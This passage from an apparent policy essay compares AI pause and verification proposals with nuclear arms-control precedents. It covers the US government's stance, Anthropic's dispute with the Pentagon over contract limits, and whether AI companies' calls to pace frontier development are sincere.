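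Daley compares this with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Each number depended partly on how much uncertainty that government would accept, as well as on science. That year's treaty left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. Scientists later spent two decades developing and testing ways to detect them, and he thinks AI is moving too fast for governments to take that long again.

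### The American position

The US government has mostly preferred to compete. In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. That May, the Commerce Department withdrew a Biden-era rule on exports of AI technology, saying it would have stifled American innovation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the November 2026 meeting in Paris, but the United States did not sign the declaration.

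The red lines campaign counts Vance among the leaders who have supported binding international guardrails, but that is hard to reconcile with his government's actions.

The US government does restrict AI when it can act alone. Goldstein reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, on national security grounds, to cut off all foreign nationals' access to its two newest models. The government has also been willing to discuss narrow limits with China, its main rival. Trump and Xi talked about guardrails on AI at a summit in 2026, and about human control of autonomous weapons that November. Two-party talks appeal to the US because it worries mainly about China. They had a similar appeal in 1972, when only the US and the Soviet Union were building large missile defences.

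American officials have also resisted limits as buyers of AI. According to the red lines campaign, Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract that restricted the use of its AI for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the company refused to drop those terms. More than a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their own companies to keep the same limits. Arms makers are usually pictured lobbying to protect a weapon, but here the supplier defended the restrictions against its military customer.

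### When AI companies ask for limits

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic published a report on AI systems that could improve themselves. The company wrote that it would "likely be a good thing" if the world could slow the technology's development to gain time. But it said a meaningful pause would need several leading companies in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check on one another.

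In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace, and seeking cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for others. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Both companies also endorsed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

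These appeals seem to count against the claim that investment turns companies against limits, because they come from some of the companies that have invested most in advanced AI. But most of the limits they have proposed would bind them only if their rivals stopped too. A company can sincerely want such a deal and still race until it gets one, or it can ask for a deal it expects to fail and lose nothing by asking.

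A pause might help the companies that are ahead. If everyone stopped at once, the leaders would keep their best models and their customers, and newcomers could not catch up. Anthropic warns that whoever carried on in secret during a pause could "inherit the lead". That risk is a good reason to insist on verification, but it also gives companies a convenient reason not to stop first.

The companies have shown restraint in some of their other activities but not in others. Anthropic gave up some sales by withholding Mythos Preview and risked a large contract by refusing the Pentagon's terms, but it also reportedly sent engineers to help with offensive hacking. Microsoft signed the Paris Call, and its president, Brad Smith, said in Barbados that AI was in some ways "moving faster than the speed of safety". In the same remarks, he said AI needed to spread faster, especially in poorer countries,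 which would also bring Microsoft more customers.

The chemical industry's support for a ban is only a partial precedent, because chemical companies didn't sell chemical weapons. A pause in AI development would restrict AI companies' main product, so their support would be more impressive if they accepted terms that burdened them. Outside evaluators are a modest burden because they may learn trade secrets or report embarrassing faults, but they don't by themselves stop a company from releasing a model.

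Lobbying would be a better guide than public letters to what these companies want. A company that means what it says should support a bill that could delay its own next model, and should not privately ask legislators to weaken it. Macron suggested that governments make market access depend on accepting the Paris Call's principles. That could provide another test, because companies that refused would lose customers. Google and Meta, which did not sign, would have to weigh those sales against the freedom they kept by staying out.
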